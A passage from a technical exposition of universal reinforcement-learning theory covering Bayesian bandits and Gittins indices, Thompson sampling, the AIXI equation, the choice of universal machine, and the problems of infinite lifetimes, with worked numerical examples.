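Learning can also be slow without any trap. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. For any order in which an agent tries the actions, there is an environment where it makes N − 1 errors before finding the right one. If describing the right action takes K bits, N is about 2^K. With K = 100, the agent could need about 10^30 attempts, whereas the bound on the squared errors of Solomonoff's predictor was about 35 for a sequence with a 100-bit program. The difference arises because the predictor sees the correct symbol after every mistake, while the agent learns only that its action was wrong. Error bounds that depend on complexity alone are therefore of little use for the agent.

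### The Bayesian bandit

Statisticians studied agents of this kind long before AIξ. In the Bernoulli bandit, each arm of a slot machine pays 1 with a fixed but unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the agent pulls one arm per cycle. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) traces the problem back to Thompson in 1933 and its classic solution to Gittins and Jones in 1974. In the clinical trial version, each arm is a treatment, each pull treats one patient, and a reward of 1 means the treatment succeeded.

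The agent starts with a Beta prior over each arm's success probability. A Beta distribution is defined on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, s and f. A success adds 1 to s, a failure adds 1 to f, and the probability of success on the next pull is s/(s + f). Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), an untried arm has a probability of 1/2, which rises to 2/3 after one success or falls to 1/3 after one failure. The possible success probabilities form a continuum, so the mixture is an integral instead of a sum. Hutter notes that most of his results for countable classes still hold in this case under mild conditions.

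Villar and colleagues maximize the discounted number of successes, counting a success k patients later as γ^k of a success now. For this goal, Gittins and Jones found that the agent can give each arm a number, now known as the Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest. The index is the guaranteed payment λ per cycle at which the agent would be indifferent between taking the payment forever and pulling the arm at least once, with the right to switch to the payment later. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019) computes it from the recursion

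V(s, f) = max { s/(s+f) − λ + γ · [s/(s+f) · V(s+1, f) + f/(s+f) · V(s, f+1)] ; 0 }.

This is expectimax in the mixture, with values measured relative to the guaranteed payment. The agent needs only s and f from the arm's history. The index is the λ at which pulling the arm is worth 0.

For γ = 0.99, the index of an untried arm with a uniform prior is 0.8699, according to Villar and colleagues. The agent would therefore pull it rather than an arm that reliably pays 0.85, even though the expected reward of the pull is only 0.5. The index exceeds the expected reward because it includes the value of what the pull may reveal. An arm with three successes and one failure has an expected reward of 4/6 but an index of only 0.8533, so the next patient receives the untried treatment. If that fails, its index drops to 0.7005 and the agent returns to the other treatment. For button B in the original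 example, the index is p/(p + (1 − p)(1 − γ)), which is as high as 0.985 for p = 0.4 because one press resolves the uncertainty.

The index greatly reduces computation. For three treatments and a search 100 patients deep, the formulas in Villar and colleagues give about 1.1 billion evaluations for the full recursion over all arms, compared with 4,851 for an index table, which works for any number of treatments. The saving depends on geometric discounting and on arms that change only when the agent pulls them. *The Gittins Index* (2025) adds that even the index of a single coin needs approximation, because the agent's beliefs about the coin can take infinitely many values.

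Hutter notes that people widely regard the Gittins solution as optimal because it maximizes expected reward under a reasonable prior, and he suggests that AIXI may be optimal by construction in the same sense. The bandit literature also has a second standard, which requires an agent's average shortfall from the best arm to shrink to zero for every possible set of success probabilities. Villar and colleagues note that a rule can meet this standard only if it never stops sampling any arm. The Gittins solution can stop sampling a better arm after some bad luck with it and settle on an inferior one.

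### When the Bayes-optimal agent catches up

Hutter's 2002 theorem concerns this second standard. He calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward per cycle approaches the optimum in every environment of the class. Suppose that for each lifetime m there is a policy π_m such that

(1/m) · (V*_ν − V^(π_m)_ν) → 0 as m grows, for every ν in M.

Then the same is true of AIξ's policy π_ξ for lifetime m. This holds even if nobody tells the agent about the policies π_m or can write them down.

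The proof needs two inequalities for the true environment μ:

w_μ · (V*_μ − V^(π_ξ)_μ) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν · (V*_ν − V^(π_ξ)_ν) ≤ Σ_ν w_ν · (V*_ν − V^(π_m)_ν).

The first inequality holds because the left-hand side is one term of the sum and no other term is negative. The second holds because π_ξ has the highest weighted average value of all policies. After division by m, the average loss of π_m in each environment goes to zero and never exceeds the largest reward. A finite number of environments carry all but an arbitrarily small part of the total weight. Their average losses go to zero, and the rest contribute at most that small part times the largest reward, so the right-hand side goes to zero. Dividing by the constant w_μ completes the proof.

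In the original button example, trying B once and then pressing the better button loses nothing in ν1 and 0.6 in ν2, for any lifetime. This policy's weighted loss is 0.36, so AIξ can lose at most 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 in ν1 and 0.36/0.6 = 0.6 in ν2. With two cycles, AIξ stays with A and loses 0.8 in ν1, close to the bound of 0.9. With a million cycles, a loss of 0.6 hardly affects the average. The division by w_μ matters more in large classes. If the true environment has a weight of 2^(−100), the bound is too loose to be useful for any realistic lifetime, although the limit is still correct.

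The condition holds for bandits and for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state repeatedly. Hutter's proof for the second class uses an agent with a lifetime of m cycles that acts randomly for roughly m^(2/3) of them and then follows the best policy for its estimates. If the lifetime is a million cycles, the agent explores for about ten thousand, or one percent. The guarantee applies to AIξ even if it does not explore randomly.

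HeavenHell violates the condition, and so does any class that contains it, including the class of all computable environments. The button example with the trap also violates it, because an agent has to press B to do well in ν1 but must not press B in the other environment.

The theorem also describes a series of agents with longer and longer lifetimes, rather than one agent that improves with age. Hutter therefore proves a second version for a single agent with an infinite lifetime and discounted rewards. This proof also has to show that the posterior weight of the true environment does not approach zero. The condition is harder to meet too, because good policies have to exist after whatever actions the agent has taken. It is hard to predict AIξ's actions, so one usually has to prove this for all possible actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes the property as roughly "off-policy asymptotic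 optimality", because it also covers histories in which something other than the agent's own policy chose the actions.

With geometric discounting, the condition can fail even where every mistake is reversible. With γ = 0.99, the agent tries button B only if ν1 has a weight above about 0.015. At a weight of 0.01 it presses A forever and, if ν1 is true, earns 0.6 per cycle instead of 1. At the same weight, an undiscounted agent with a finite lifetime tries B once that lifetime reaches 149 cycles. The discounted agent always looks about the same distance ahead, so the benefit of learning whether ν1 is true never grows.

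### Thompson sampling

Using the same posterior weights differently gives an agent that does catch up. Thompson sampling (Thompson, 1933) picks one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights, and acts as if it were the true one. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adapts the method to environments with long-term consequences. The agent follows the sampled environment's optimal policy long enough to collect nearly all of the remaining discounted reward, then samples again.

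With a weight of 0.01 on ν1, this agent presses A until it samples ν1, which takes 100 samples on average. Then it presses B and learns whether ν1 is the true environment. Leike and colleagues prove that in any countable class containing the true environment, the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero. They note that Bayes-optimal agents generally lack this property. They also show that the agent can keep making detours that lose reward forever, as long as these become rare. The convergence result does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because it compares the agent with the best still possible after the agent's own history.

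The extra exploration can lose a lot of reward. In one of their examples, the first arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 1 − ε. Of the n other arms, one gives 1 and the rest give 0. If ε is small, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first arm. Thompson sampling never chooses that arm, because it isn't the best in any of the possible environments, and it tries about n/2 arms before finding the right one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.001, over a hundred cycles the Bayes-optimal agent loses 0.1 and Thompson sampling loses about 50.

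Traps are a greater danger. In HeavenHell with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, AIξ chooses correctly with probability 0.9 under the prior, and Thompson sampling with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. Thompson sampling still counts as asymptotically optimal, because all actions are equally good for an agent already in hell. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure. They have to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes to show that its total losses grow more slowly than time.

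An agent needs a good prior to avoid real traps and recognize imaginary ones. Hutter proposes a prior that weights programs by their length.

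## AIXI: a mixture over all computable environments

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for a class that contains every computable environment. It uses the same expectimax formula as AIμ, except that the probability inside the formula now comes from programs:

a_t = argmax_(a_t) Σ_(e_t) max_(a_(t+1)) Σ_(e_(t+1)) … max_(a_m) Σ_(e_m) (r_t + … + r_m) · Σ_(q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = e_1…e_m) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here U is the universal machine, q is a program for it, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits.

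### Reading the equation

The last sum runs over all programs q that print exactly the percepts e_1…e_m when they receive the actions a_1…a_m. The first t − 1 actions and percepts are the agent's real history, and the rest belong to a future that the agent is considering. The sum therefore includes only programs that fit the history and would produce that future. Each contributes 2^(−ℓ(q)). Here q includes only the bits that U has read by the time it prints e_m, because otherwise the sum would count the same program again for every string of useless bits added to its end.

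The bracket (r_t + … + r_m) is the total reward in that future. It excludes earlier rewards because no action can change them now. The sums over percepts and the maxima over actions work backwards from the last cycle, as they did for AIμ. The agent takes the action given by the argmax, receives a real percept e_t, and repeats the calculation with a history one cycle longer.

The AIXI equation omits the denominator in AIξ's posterior weights. Here the denominator would be the total weight of the programs that fit the history, which is the same for every action, so dividing by it would not change which action is best. Like AIμ, AIXI also has a functional form, in which it chooses the policy π that maximizes Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R_t(π, q), where q runs over the programs that fit the history.

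In his 2012 overview, Hutter credits the ideas behind AIXI to seven thinkers. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence, which the last sum does by including all consistent programs. Ockham preferred simple hypotheses, and Kolmogorov's measure of complexity quantifies that preference. Bellman's equations are used for planning. The other three thinkers are Turing, Bayes and Solomonoff.

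### A machine with three programs

A box has a left lever and a right lever. In each cycle the agent presses one of them, and the box releases either a food pellet (reward 1) or nothing (reward 0). The agent observes nothing else, and its lifetime is three cycles. Suppose only three programs make the machine print anything.

| Program | Length | Weight | When the box releases a pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
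| 00 | 2 bits | 1/4 | whenever the agent presses left |
| 010 | 3 bits | 1/8 | whenever the agent presses right |
| 011 | 3 bits | 1/8 | whenever the agent switches levers, so never in cycle 1 |

This machine is far too small to be universal, but the equation applies to it in the same way. The next table shows what follows each possible first cycle, up to the end of the agent's lifetime. The last column gives each program's total reward times its weight.

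| First action | First reward | Programs left | Best later actions | Weighted total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 00 | left, left | 3 · 1/4 = 6/8 |
| left | 0 | 010 and 011 | right, then either | 2 · 1/8 + 1 · 1/8 = 3/8 |
| right | 1 | 010 | right, right | 3 · 1/8 = 3/8 |
| right | 0 | 00 and 011 | left, left | 2 · 1/4 + 1 · 1/8 = 5/8 |

Starting with left has a value of 6/8 + 3/8 = 9/8, and starting with right has a value of 3/8 + 5/8 = 1, so AIXI presses left. The three weights add up to 1/2, and dividing each value by 1/2 gives the expected number of pellets, 2.25 for left and 2 for right.

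Suppose the agent presses left and gets nothing. This history contradicts program 00, so the equation for cycle 2 contains only 010 and 011. If the agent presses right, both programs release a pellet. In cycle 3 they then reward different levers, so the agent can get a pellet from only one of them, and right is worth 3/8. If the agent presses left again, neither program releases a pellet in cycle 2, but both release one in cycle 3 if it presses right, so left is worth 2/8. AIXI therefore switches to the right lever. When a pellet arrives, both programs still fit the history, so the two levers tie in cycle 3.

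The first action depends on the lengths of the programs. If the rule of program 00 took 4 bits instead of 2, its weight would be 1/16. Starting with left would then be worth 9/16 and starting with right 11/16, so AIXI would start with right.

A universal machine has infinitely many programs, so more than two would fit any history. After the first cycle without reward, a longer program that behaves like 00 but releases nothing in cycle 1 would still fit. If this exception took 7 more bits, the program would have a weight of 1/512, compared with 1/8 for each of the 3-bit programs. The hypothesis that the left lever yields reward would then keep a little under 1 percent of the three programs' combined weight.

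### Weights on semimeasures

The other definition of AIXI starts from the mixture in the previous section and takes a very large class of environments:

ξ(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ over ν in M of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t).

AIXI is the agent that uses this ξ in expectimax. M is the class of all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. These environments can involve chance, so a single ν can give warm water a probability of 0.9. In a semimeasure, the probabilities of all possible next percepts may add up to less than the probability of the history so far. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can approach ν's probabilities from below without giving a bound on the remaining error. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that prints ν's number in a fixed list of the class. Because the class is so large, assuming that it contains the true environment is rather weak, as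 Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI*.

A smaller class, containing only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate to any desired accuracy, would not contain its own mixture. Suppose a program could calculate ρ, a mixture that gives every such environment a positive weight. A second program could then use ρ to build another environment. In each cycle, it would calculate ρ's prediction and produce a percept to which ρ gives a probability of at most 0.6. Such a percept always exists, because two percepts cannot both have a probability above 1/2. After 100 cycles, ρ would give the percepts so far a probability below 10^(−22), and this probability would keep shrinking towards zero. But the new environment is itself computable and deterministic. If it had a positive weight w in ρ, the probability could never fall below w. The environment therefore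 has no positive weight in ρ, which contradicts the assumption that ρ includes every environment in the class.

The construction fails for a mixture that a program can only approach from below, because the second program would never know when its estimate was good enough. ξ is such a mixture. One can approach K(ν) from above, and therefore 2^(−K(ν)) from below, and then add up the rising estimates for all ν. The same is true of Solomonoff's predictor M(x), which, as Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, notes, is not computable but dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. In the case of ξ, dominance means that for every ν in the class,

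ξ(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t).

This follows directly from the definition, because the right-hand side is one term of the sum and no other term is negative.

### How the two definitions are related

The AIXI equation adds up deterministic programs, while the mixture over M adds up environments that can be random. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show how to turn one sum into the other. They work with predictors of bit sequences, without actions. Every program that makes their universal machine print something has two parts: a code word I(i), which names some machine T_i, and an input p for that machine. Grouping the programs by code word gives

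M(x) = Σ over i of 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · λ_i(x),

where λ_i(x) is the probability that T_i prints a string starting with x if its input consists of fair coin tosses. Each λ_i is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and every lower semicomputable semimeasure is one of the λ_i, apart from the value it gives the empty string. The sum over programs is therefore already a mixture of semimeasures.

For example, suppose that a box releases a pellet or nothing by a fair coin toss in every cycle, whatever the agent does, and that the code word for this rule has 12 bits. The machine reads one more bit per cycle and prints it as the reward. Each sequence of ten rewards then comes from one 22-bit program, whose weight of 2^(−22) is the weight of the rule, 2^(−12), times the probability of the sequence, 2^(−10). Together, the 1,024 deterministic programs of this kind have weight 2^(−12) and behave like a random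 environment. The machine can also produce uneven odds, such as those of the unreliable boiler, by treating its input as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1 and reading until it is clear whether the number is below 0.9.

Wood and colleagues also prove the converse. Given a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with positive weights that a program can approach from below, they construct a universal machine whose programs reproduce the mixture. They split each weight into powers of two and assign a code word to each power. For instance, a semimeasure with weight 3/16 gets a 3-bit code word and a 4-bit code word, because 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. The two constructions therefore yield exactly the same set of predictors.

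For one fixed machine, however, the sum over programs and the sum with weights 2^(−K(ν)) can be different members of that set. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, which uses the result of Wood and colleagues for environments with actions, calls the two definitions "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". Each is at least some positive constant times the other. This constant hardly matters for prediction in the long run, but it can change an action. In the button example from the previous section, with a lifetime of three cycles, the agent tries button B if the environment where B gives reward has a weight of 0.4, but not if it has a weight of 0.2, even though the probabilities in these two mixtures never differ by more than a factor of 2.

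Some authors define a universal predictor as any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others. Wood and colleagues show that this definition includes predictors that are not sums over programs. They take a dominant semimeasure, set the probability of each possible first bit to exactly 1/2, and halve the probabilities of all longer strings. The result is still dominant, but its first-bit probabilities sum to 1, whereas those of any sum over programs sum to less than 1. Dominance is enough to prove that predictions converge, and the paper leaves open whether the narrower definition, which requires a sum over programs, has any further advantage.

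### Programs that stop printing

Suppose the lever box has a fourth program, 100, with weight 1/8. In cycle 1 it releases a pellet if the agent presses right and nothing if the agent presses left. It then computes forever without printing another percept. After the agent presses right and receives a pellet, 010 and 100 both fit the history and have equal weights. Only 010 will print a second percept, so the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to 1/2, and the other half is semimeasure loss. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the same reason for the loss in Solomonoff's predictor: some programs print x and then nothing more.

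The two forms of expectimax also give different results with the new program. The program never prints three percepts, so the AIXI equation with m = 3 excludes it, including its pellet in cycle 1, and left still has the higher value, 9/8 to 1. The recursive form adds each reward as it arrives, so it would include the pellet and raise the value of right to 9/8, producing a tie. A later section discusses how an agent should interpret the missing probability.

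No algorithm can find all the programs that stop printing, so the problem can't be fixed by deleting them. Given any program p, one can build an environment that prints one percept, then runs p, and prints further percepts only if p halts. This environment stops printing exactly when p runs forever. An algorithm that could recognize such environments would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Even if a program runs for a billion steps without printing a percept, it may print one on the next step. One can only run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight when it prints the right percepts. The total rises towards the true value, which is why lower semicomputable semimeasures are the natural class here.

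One can still define a mixture that excludes the programs that stop, even if no algorithm can identify them. Leike and Hutter report that this exclusion can make Solomonoff's predictor harder to compute. The ordinary predictor's conditional probabilities are limit computable, which means a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right value, although nobody can tell when a guess is close. Without the programs that stop, neither the predictor nor its conditional probabilities are limit computable, at least for some universal machines. Another remedy keeps all the programs and rescales the probabilities of the next percept to add up to 1. The rescaled predictor is limit computable, but a program can no longer approach it from below.

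No choice of universal machine removes the loss. Wood and colleagues prove that after any string x, the missing share of the probability is at least c · 2^(−K(ℓ(x))), where ℓ(x) is the length of x and c > 0 depends only on the machine. The proof uses a short program that runs any other program until it has printed ℓ(x) bits and then stops. So for every program whose output starts with x, there is another that prints only x and is longer only by the bits needed for the stopping routine and the number ℓ(x). For a string of 1,024 bits, encoding ℓ(x) takes about 17 bits plus a constant, by a standard bound.

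The loss also affects how close AIXI is to being computable. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, since otherwise no algorithm could approximate it and it would be useless as a guide for practical research. They show that for some universal machines, the unrolled form of AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not limit computable, even if its actions need only be nearly optimal. In that form, the agent counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no program can identify these by guessing and revising its guesses. In the recursive form, an agent whose value is within any fixed margin of the best is limit computable. An exactly optimal agent still has the same problem with ties as AIμ.

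### What AIXI learns to predict

By dominance, the probability that the true environment μ assigns to the percepts so far is at most 2^(K(μ)) times the probability that ξ assigns to them. The logarithm of this ratio rises on average whenever ξ predicts worse than μ. Because the logarithm cannot exceed a fixed limit, the total expected error must be finite. If there are two possible percepts, the sum of the expected squared differences between ξ's and μ's predictions has essentially the same bound as the errors of Solomonoff's predictor, with K(μ) as the complexity. When K(μ) is 100 bits, the bound is about 35, so on average the predictions can differ by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 cycles.

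The bound holds for any sequence of actions because ξ and μ both take the actions as inputs. It requires μ to be computable, which excludes a world that contains AIXI itself, a problem covered in a later section.

The bound covers only the actions the agent takes. Suppose a 20-bit program and a 25-bit program both release a pellet whenever the agent presses left, but only the 25-bit program releases one when the agent presses right. The odds start at 32 to 1 in favor of the shorter program and are unchanged after a million left presses. If these are the only programs, AIXI has no reason to press right, since left always yields at least as much reward. If the 25-bit program is the true environment, AIXI will be certain that left releases a pellet, but will forever assign a probability of only 1/33 to right releasing one, even though it always would.

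This mistake doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the right lever is no better than the left. In the button example with an imaginary trap, the same kind of mistake reduced its reward by 0.4 in every cycle. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* states the general result in terms of value. While AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take need not converge.

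Concluding that AIXI's actions approach those of AIμ requires an extra condition. For an agent with a bounded horizon, it is enough that ξ's errors about the other actions never exceed some constant times its errors about the action taken. The share of cycles in which AIXI makes a clearly worse choice than AIμ then goes to zero. But some environments of practical interest violate this condition, as does the lever example, where the error about left vanishes while the error about right stays at 32/33.

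### What remains to be chosen

Somebody has to choose the universal machine U, the last cycle m and the sets of actions and percepts in the AIXI equation, although Hutter presents AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters.

The two sets determine what the agent can do and perceive, and they also affect the lengths of the programs. For example, a program for a shower that displays the water temperature to a hundredth of a degree must print more than "warm" or "cold". Under AIXI's original theory, this should introduce no bias as long as the sets are simple enough, such as the set of all strings of 2^16 bits.

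The choice of U matters more. If one machine can run the programs of another with a 20-bit interpreter, it may need up to 20 more bits to describe an environment, which can reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. This raises the bound on the total squared prediction error by only about 7, but much smaller changes in the weights can reverse an agent's first action, as they did in the lever box. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural machine. He gave a machine more probability the more easily other machines could simulate it, and looked for a distribution that this rule would leave unchanged, but no such distribution exists.

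The same paper proves that a badly chosen machine can fix AIXI's behaviour almost completely. For any computable policy π, such as "always press left", some universal machine makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected reward under an ordinary mixture ξ is more than a small amount ε. The machine's mixture is a dogmatic prior like the one in the previous section, with weight 1/2 on the environment that punishes any deviation from π and weight ε/2 on ξ. These odds stay the same while the agent follows π. With ε = 0.01 and a highest possible value of 1, following π is worth more than 0.01, while deviating is worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The bad machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. If π is simple, the ordinary machine also needs only a short interpreter to run the bad machine's programs, so a rule that requires short interpreters would not exclude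 the bad machine. The paper therefore concludes that no optimality claim for AIXI is both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine.

The last cycle m still has to be chosen. As in the two-button example, this choice can determine whether the agent explores at all, and an agent meant for every computable environment has no particular task to set the right value.

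## Finite and infinite lifetimes

All the agents so far add up rewards until a last cycle m. In his 2007 article, Hutter calls this horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, but later results on badly chosen universal machines suggest that the choice of machine is another.

In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) compares two agents to show how the better policy depends on the lifetime m. The first receives a reward of 0.5 per cycle from the start. The second spends 90 cycles searching, with an average reward of 0.1 per cycle, and then receives 1 per cycle. Their total rewards are 50 and 19 after 100 cycles, 81 each after 162, and 500 and 919 after 1,000. An agent choosing between these policies should therefore search only if m is more than 162.

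### A known last cycle

If the operators know they will switch the agent off after cycle m, using that m in the formula is correct. The agent also has no reason to change its plans as it gets older, because in cycle 40 it is still maximizing the rewards up to the same last cycle as in cycle 1. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, count this as an advantage, but object that somebody has to know the lifetime beforehand. In practice, the lifetime usually isn't known beforehand. As Hutter pointed out in his 2000 report, people often decide how long to run a system by looking at its outputs. The lifetime then depends on the agent's actions, which the formula can't compute until it is given a lifetime.

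If the lifetime m is too small, the agent has no goal after cycle m. Leike and Hutter set the value of every policy to 0 after the last cycle, so an agent built for 1,000 cycles and left running for 2,000 has no reason to prefer one action over another in the second half. A small m also makes the agent explore too little, like the agent with a short lifetime in the two-button example.

Hutter keeps m finite mainly because the limit of an infinite lifetime might not exist. A finite lifetime also makes AIXI somewhat easier to approximate. Leike and Hutter show that a nearly optimal version is then limit computable even in the unrolled form, where an infinite lifetime can prevent this. For any single m, even the exactly optimal policy is computable in a trivial sense. There are only finitely many histories of up to m cycles, so some program contains a table of the best action for each, although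 nobody knows how to find that program. Leike and Hutter therefore treat m as an input and ask for one program that works for every lifetime.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that for any finite lifetime m, an especially bad choice of universal machine makes all actions equally good to AIXI. With two actions, such a machine can read m extra bits at the start of every program, one for each cycle, and swap the effects of the actions in each cycle whose bit is 1. The bits for the current and later cycles have not yet influenced any percept, so each action is equally likely to have either effect, whatever the agent has seen. This construction doesn't work for an infinite lifetime because it would need infinitely many extra bits, and no finite program could then describe an ordinary environment.

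### Immortal agents are lazy

Planning without a last cycle can go wrong, though it seems natural when the lifetime is unknown. Hutter gives his main example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". Each day the agent either works, for a reward of 0, or rests. After s consecutive days of work, it can take s² days of holiday, with a reward of 1 per day. Resting without having earned a holiday gives a reward of 0.

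An agent that keeps repeating s days of work and s² days of holiday gets an average reward of s/(s + 1) per day. This is 1/2 for s = 1, 2/3 for s = 2 and 10/11 for s = 10, so longer stretches of work give a higher average. If the last day is m, the best plan is one stretch of work followed by one holiday, with s chosen so that s + s² = m. For m = 110, the agent works for 10 days, rests for 100 and gets a total reward of 100. Repeating two days of work and four days off would give only about 73. In general, the highest total reward is m + ½ − √(m + ¼).

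| Last day m | Days of work | Days of holiday, and total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The plan is excellent for every finite lifetime m, and the share of life spent working shrinks as m grows. But the holiday also starts later as m grows, so on any given day, an agent that has always worked should keep working if m is large enough. With an infinite lifetime, this is true every day, so the agent works forever and earns nothing. Alternating single days of work and rest would have earned an average of 1/2 per day.

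AIμ fails this way even though it knows the rule, so better learning would not help. Hutter thinks AIXI would probably fail too. It would try both actions for a while and discover the rule. The simplest programs that fit its history would then dominate the mixture, and it would plan as AIμ does.

### A payment that grows with waiting

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an even simpler case. The agent can collect a reward only once, in any cycle. The reward in cycle t is 1 − 1/t, so it is 0.5 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100. If the last cycle is m, the agent should collect in cycle m. If there is no last cycle, waiting one more cycle always increases the reward, but never collecting gives 0. The agent can get as close to 1 as it likes but can't reach it, so no optimal policy exists.

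The earlier agent that could name any whole number had the same problem because it had infinitely many actions. This agent can only wait or collect in each cycle, but it has infinitely many plans because there are infinitely many cycles.

The problem also differs slightly from the one in the work example, where many policies earn an infinite total and the sum can't rank them. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) avoids infinite totals by considering only environments in which the total reward is bounded, so it needs neither a discount nor a horizon. But the payment environment meets this condition too, since its total never exceeds 1. The paper uses the values to measure how intelligent a given agent is, which requires only a finite value for each policy, whereas defining an agent as the one with the highest value requires that a highest value exist.

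To ensure this, Lattimore and Hutter add the condition that, under every policy, the expected reward still to come approaches zero over time. They do not specify whether it must do so at a common rate for all policies, but the payment example shows that it must. An agent that collects in some cycle has nothing more to earn afterwards, so the condition holds for each policy separately. Yet in every cycle, some policy still has a reward of nearly 1 to come.

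One could settle for a nearly optimal agent, which can collect in cycle 100 or later and still come within 0.01 of the best possible payment. But it must then collect in the cycle it chose. If it reaches cycle 100 and again accepts any plan within 0.01 of the best, it may postpone the payment until cycle 200, and so on forever.

### Taking the limit one action at a time

Hutter also considers a definition of an infinite-lifetime agent that always yields an action. For each n, it uses the set of actions that are best, given the history so far, for at least one lifetime ending in cycle n or later. This set can lose members as n grows, but it never becomes empty. If there are finitely many actions, at least one therefore stays in the set for every n. The agent takes such an action, for instance the first in alphabetical order.

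The construction works even when the best action keeps changing as the lifetime grows. Suppose the agent chooses a red or a blue ticket in cycle 1, and its later actions have no effect. The red ticket pays 1 per cycle in cycle 1, cycles 4–7, cycles 16–31 and so on, and the blue ticket pays 1 per cycle in all the cycles between. By cycle 7 the red ticket has paid 5 and the blue ticket 2. By cycle 15 the totals are 5 for red and 10 for blue, and by cycle 31 they are 21 and 10. Each ticket is best for arbitrarily large lifetimes, so the construction permits either choice.

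The construction does not help the lazy agent, however. On any day of unbroken work, "work" is the best action for all sufficiently large m, so it is the only action allowed. In the payment example, the only allowed action is "wait". The agent repeats the construction in every cycle and can use longer lifetimes each time. Each of its actions belongs to the best plan for some finite lifetime, but the whole sequence matches none of these plans, because they all eventually include taking the holiday or collecting the payment.

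### Average reward

Another option is to rank policies by their long-run average reward per cycle. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls this average the gain and suggests it for problems in which total reward is unbounded and discounting is inappropriate.

In the work example, it does produce a sensible policy. The agent can work one day and rest one, then work two and rest four, then work three and rest nine, and so on. After ten rounds it has rested for 385 of 440 days, or 87.5 percent, and after a hundred rounds 98.5 percent. Its average approaches 1, the highest possible, whereas an agent that always works averages 0.

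But an infinite average doesn't reflect any finite stretch of bad behaviour. Legg's second agent has an average of 1 despite its 90 poor cycles, and would still have that average after a million poor cycles. An agent that earned 1 from the start would have the same average. Hutter makes the same objection using a policy that is arbitrary for the first k cycles and optimal afterwards. In the payment example, the average is 0 for every policy, so an agent that never collects does as well as one that collects 0.99. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) contrasts this insensitivity to timing with discounted rewards, whose value depends on when they arrive.

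The differential gain can separate policies with the same average. It subtracts the average ρ from each reward and adds up the differences:

(r_1 − ρ) + (r_2 − ρ) + (r_3 − ρ) + …

For Legg's second agent, the first 90 terms add up to 90 · (0.1 − 1) = −81 and the rest are 0. An agent that earned 1 from the start would have a differential gain of 0, so it would rank higher. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* describes a similar tie-breaker, bias optimality, which prefers the policy with the larger total reward over an initial segment.

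Hutter notes that the differential gain is well defined in Markov decision processes with a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states to which the agent keeps returning. An early mistake then loses a limited amount of reward. In more general environments, the differential gain may be infinite or may oscillate without settling. Hutter is willing to accept infinite values because they can still be ranked, but this doesn't help much in the work example. Any policy with an average of 1 has to work on infinitely many days and therefore has a differential gain of minus infinity, whether its holidays grow quickly or slowly. In the payment example, ρ is 0, so the differential gain equals the payment, and again there is no best date.

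Even the average reward may not converge. With the red ticket, it keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, because each run of cycles is twice as long as the one before. Hutter uses this sequence as one of his counterexamples. He regards the difficulties with the differential gain as the old convergence problem in a slightly different form.

### Independent episodes

The length of the lifetime does not matter when an environment consists of independent episodes, like the chess games in fixed blocks of cycles described earlier. In that case, μ is a product of one factor per episode, each containing only that episode's actions and percepts. Letting m go to infinity therefore does not change AIμ's behavior.

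Suppose that in the work example earned holidays expire every 110 days, and work in one block does not count towards the next. An immortal AIμ would then work for 10 days and rest for 100 in each block. Likewise, if a new payment became available every 100 cycles and the old one expired, the agent would collect 0.99 each time. Hutter considers independent episodes too restrictive to cover all of AI, though they are common in practice because people often want a system to solve one problem after another.

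An agent that is still learning has a reason to look past the current episode. In the two-button example, an agent that knows its environment can treat each press as a separate episode and choose the better button with a horizon of one cycle. AIξ needs a longer horizon because what it learns from one press helps it choose later ones. Even when every environment in the mixture ξ is a product over episodes, ξ itself is not. The infinite limit still causes no problem in this example, because the best first action is B for every m ≥ 3.

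### A very large lifetime

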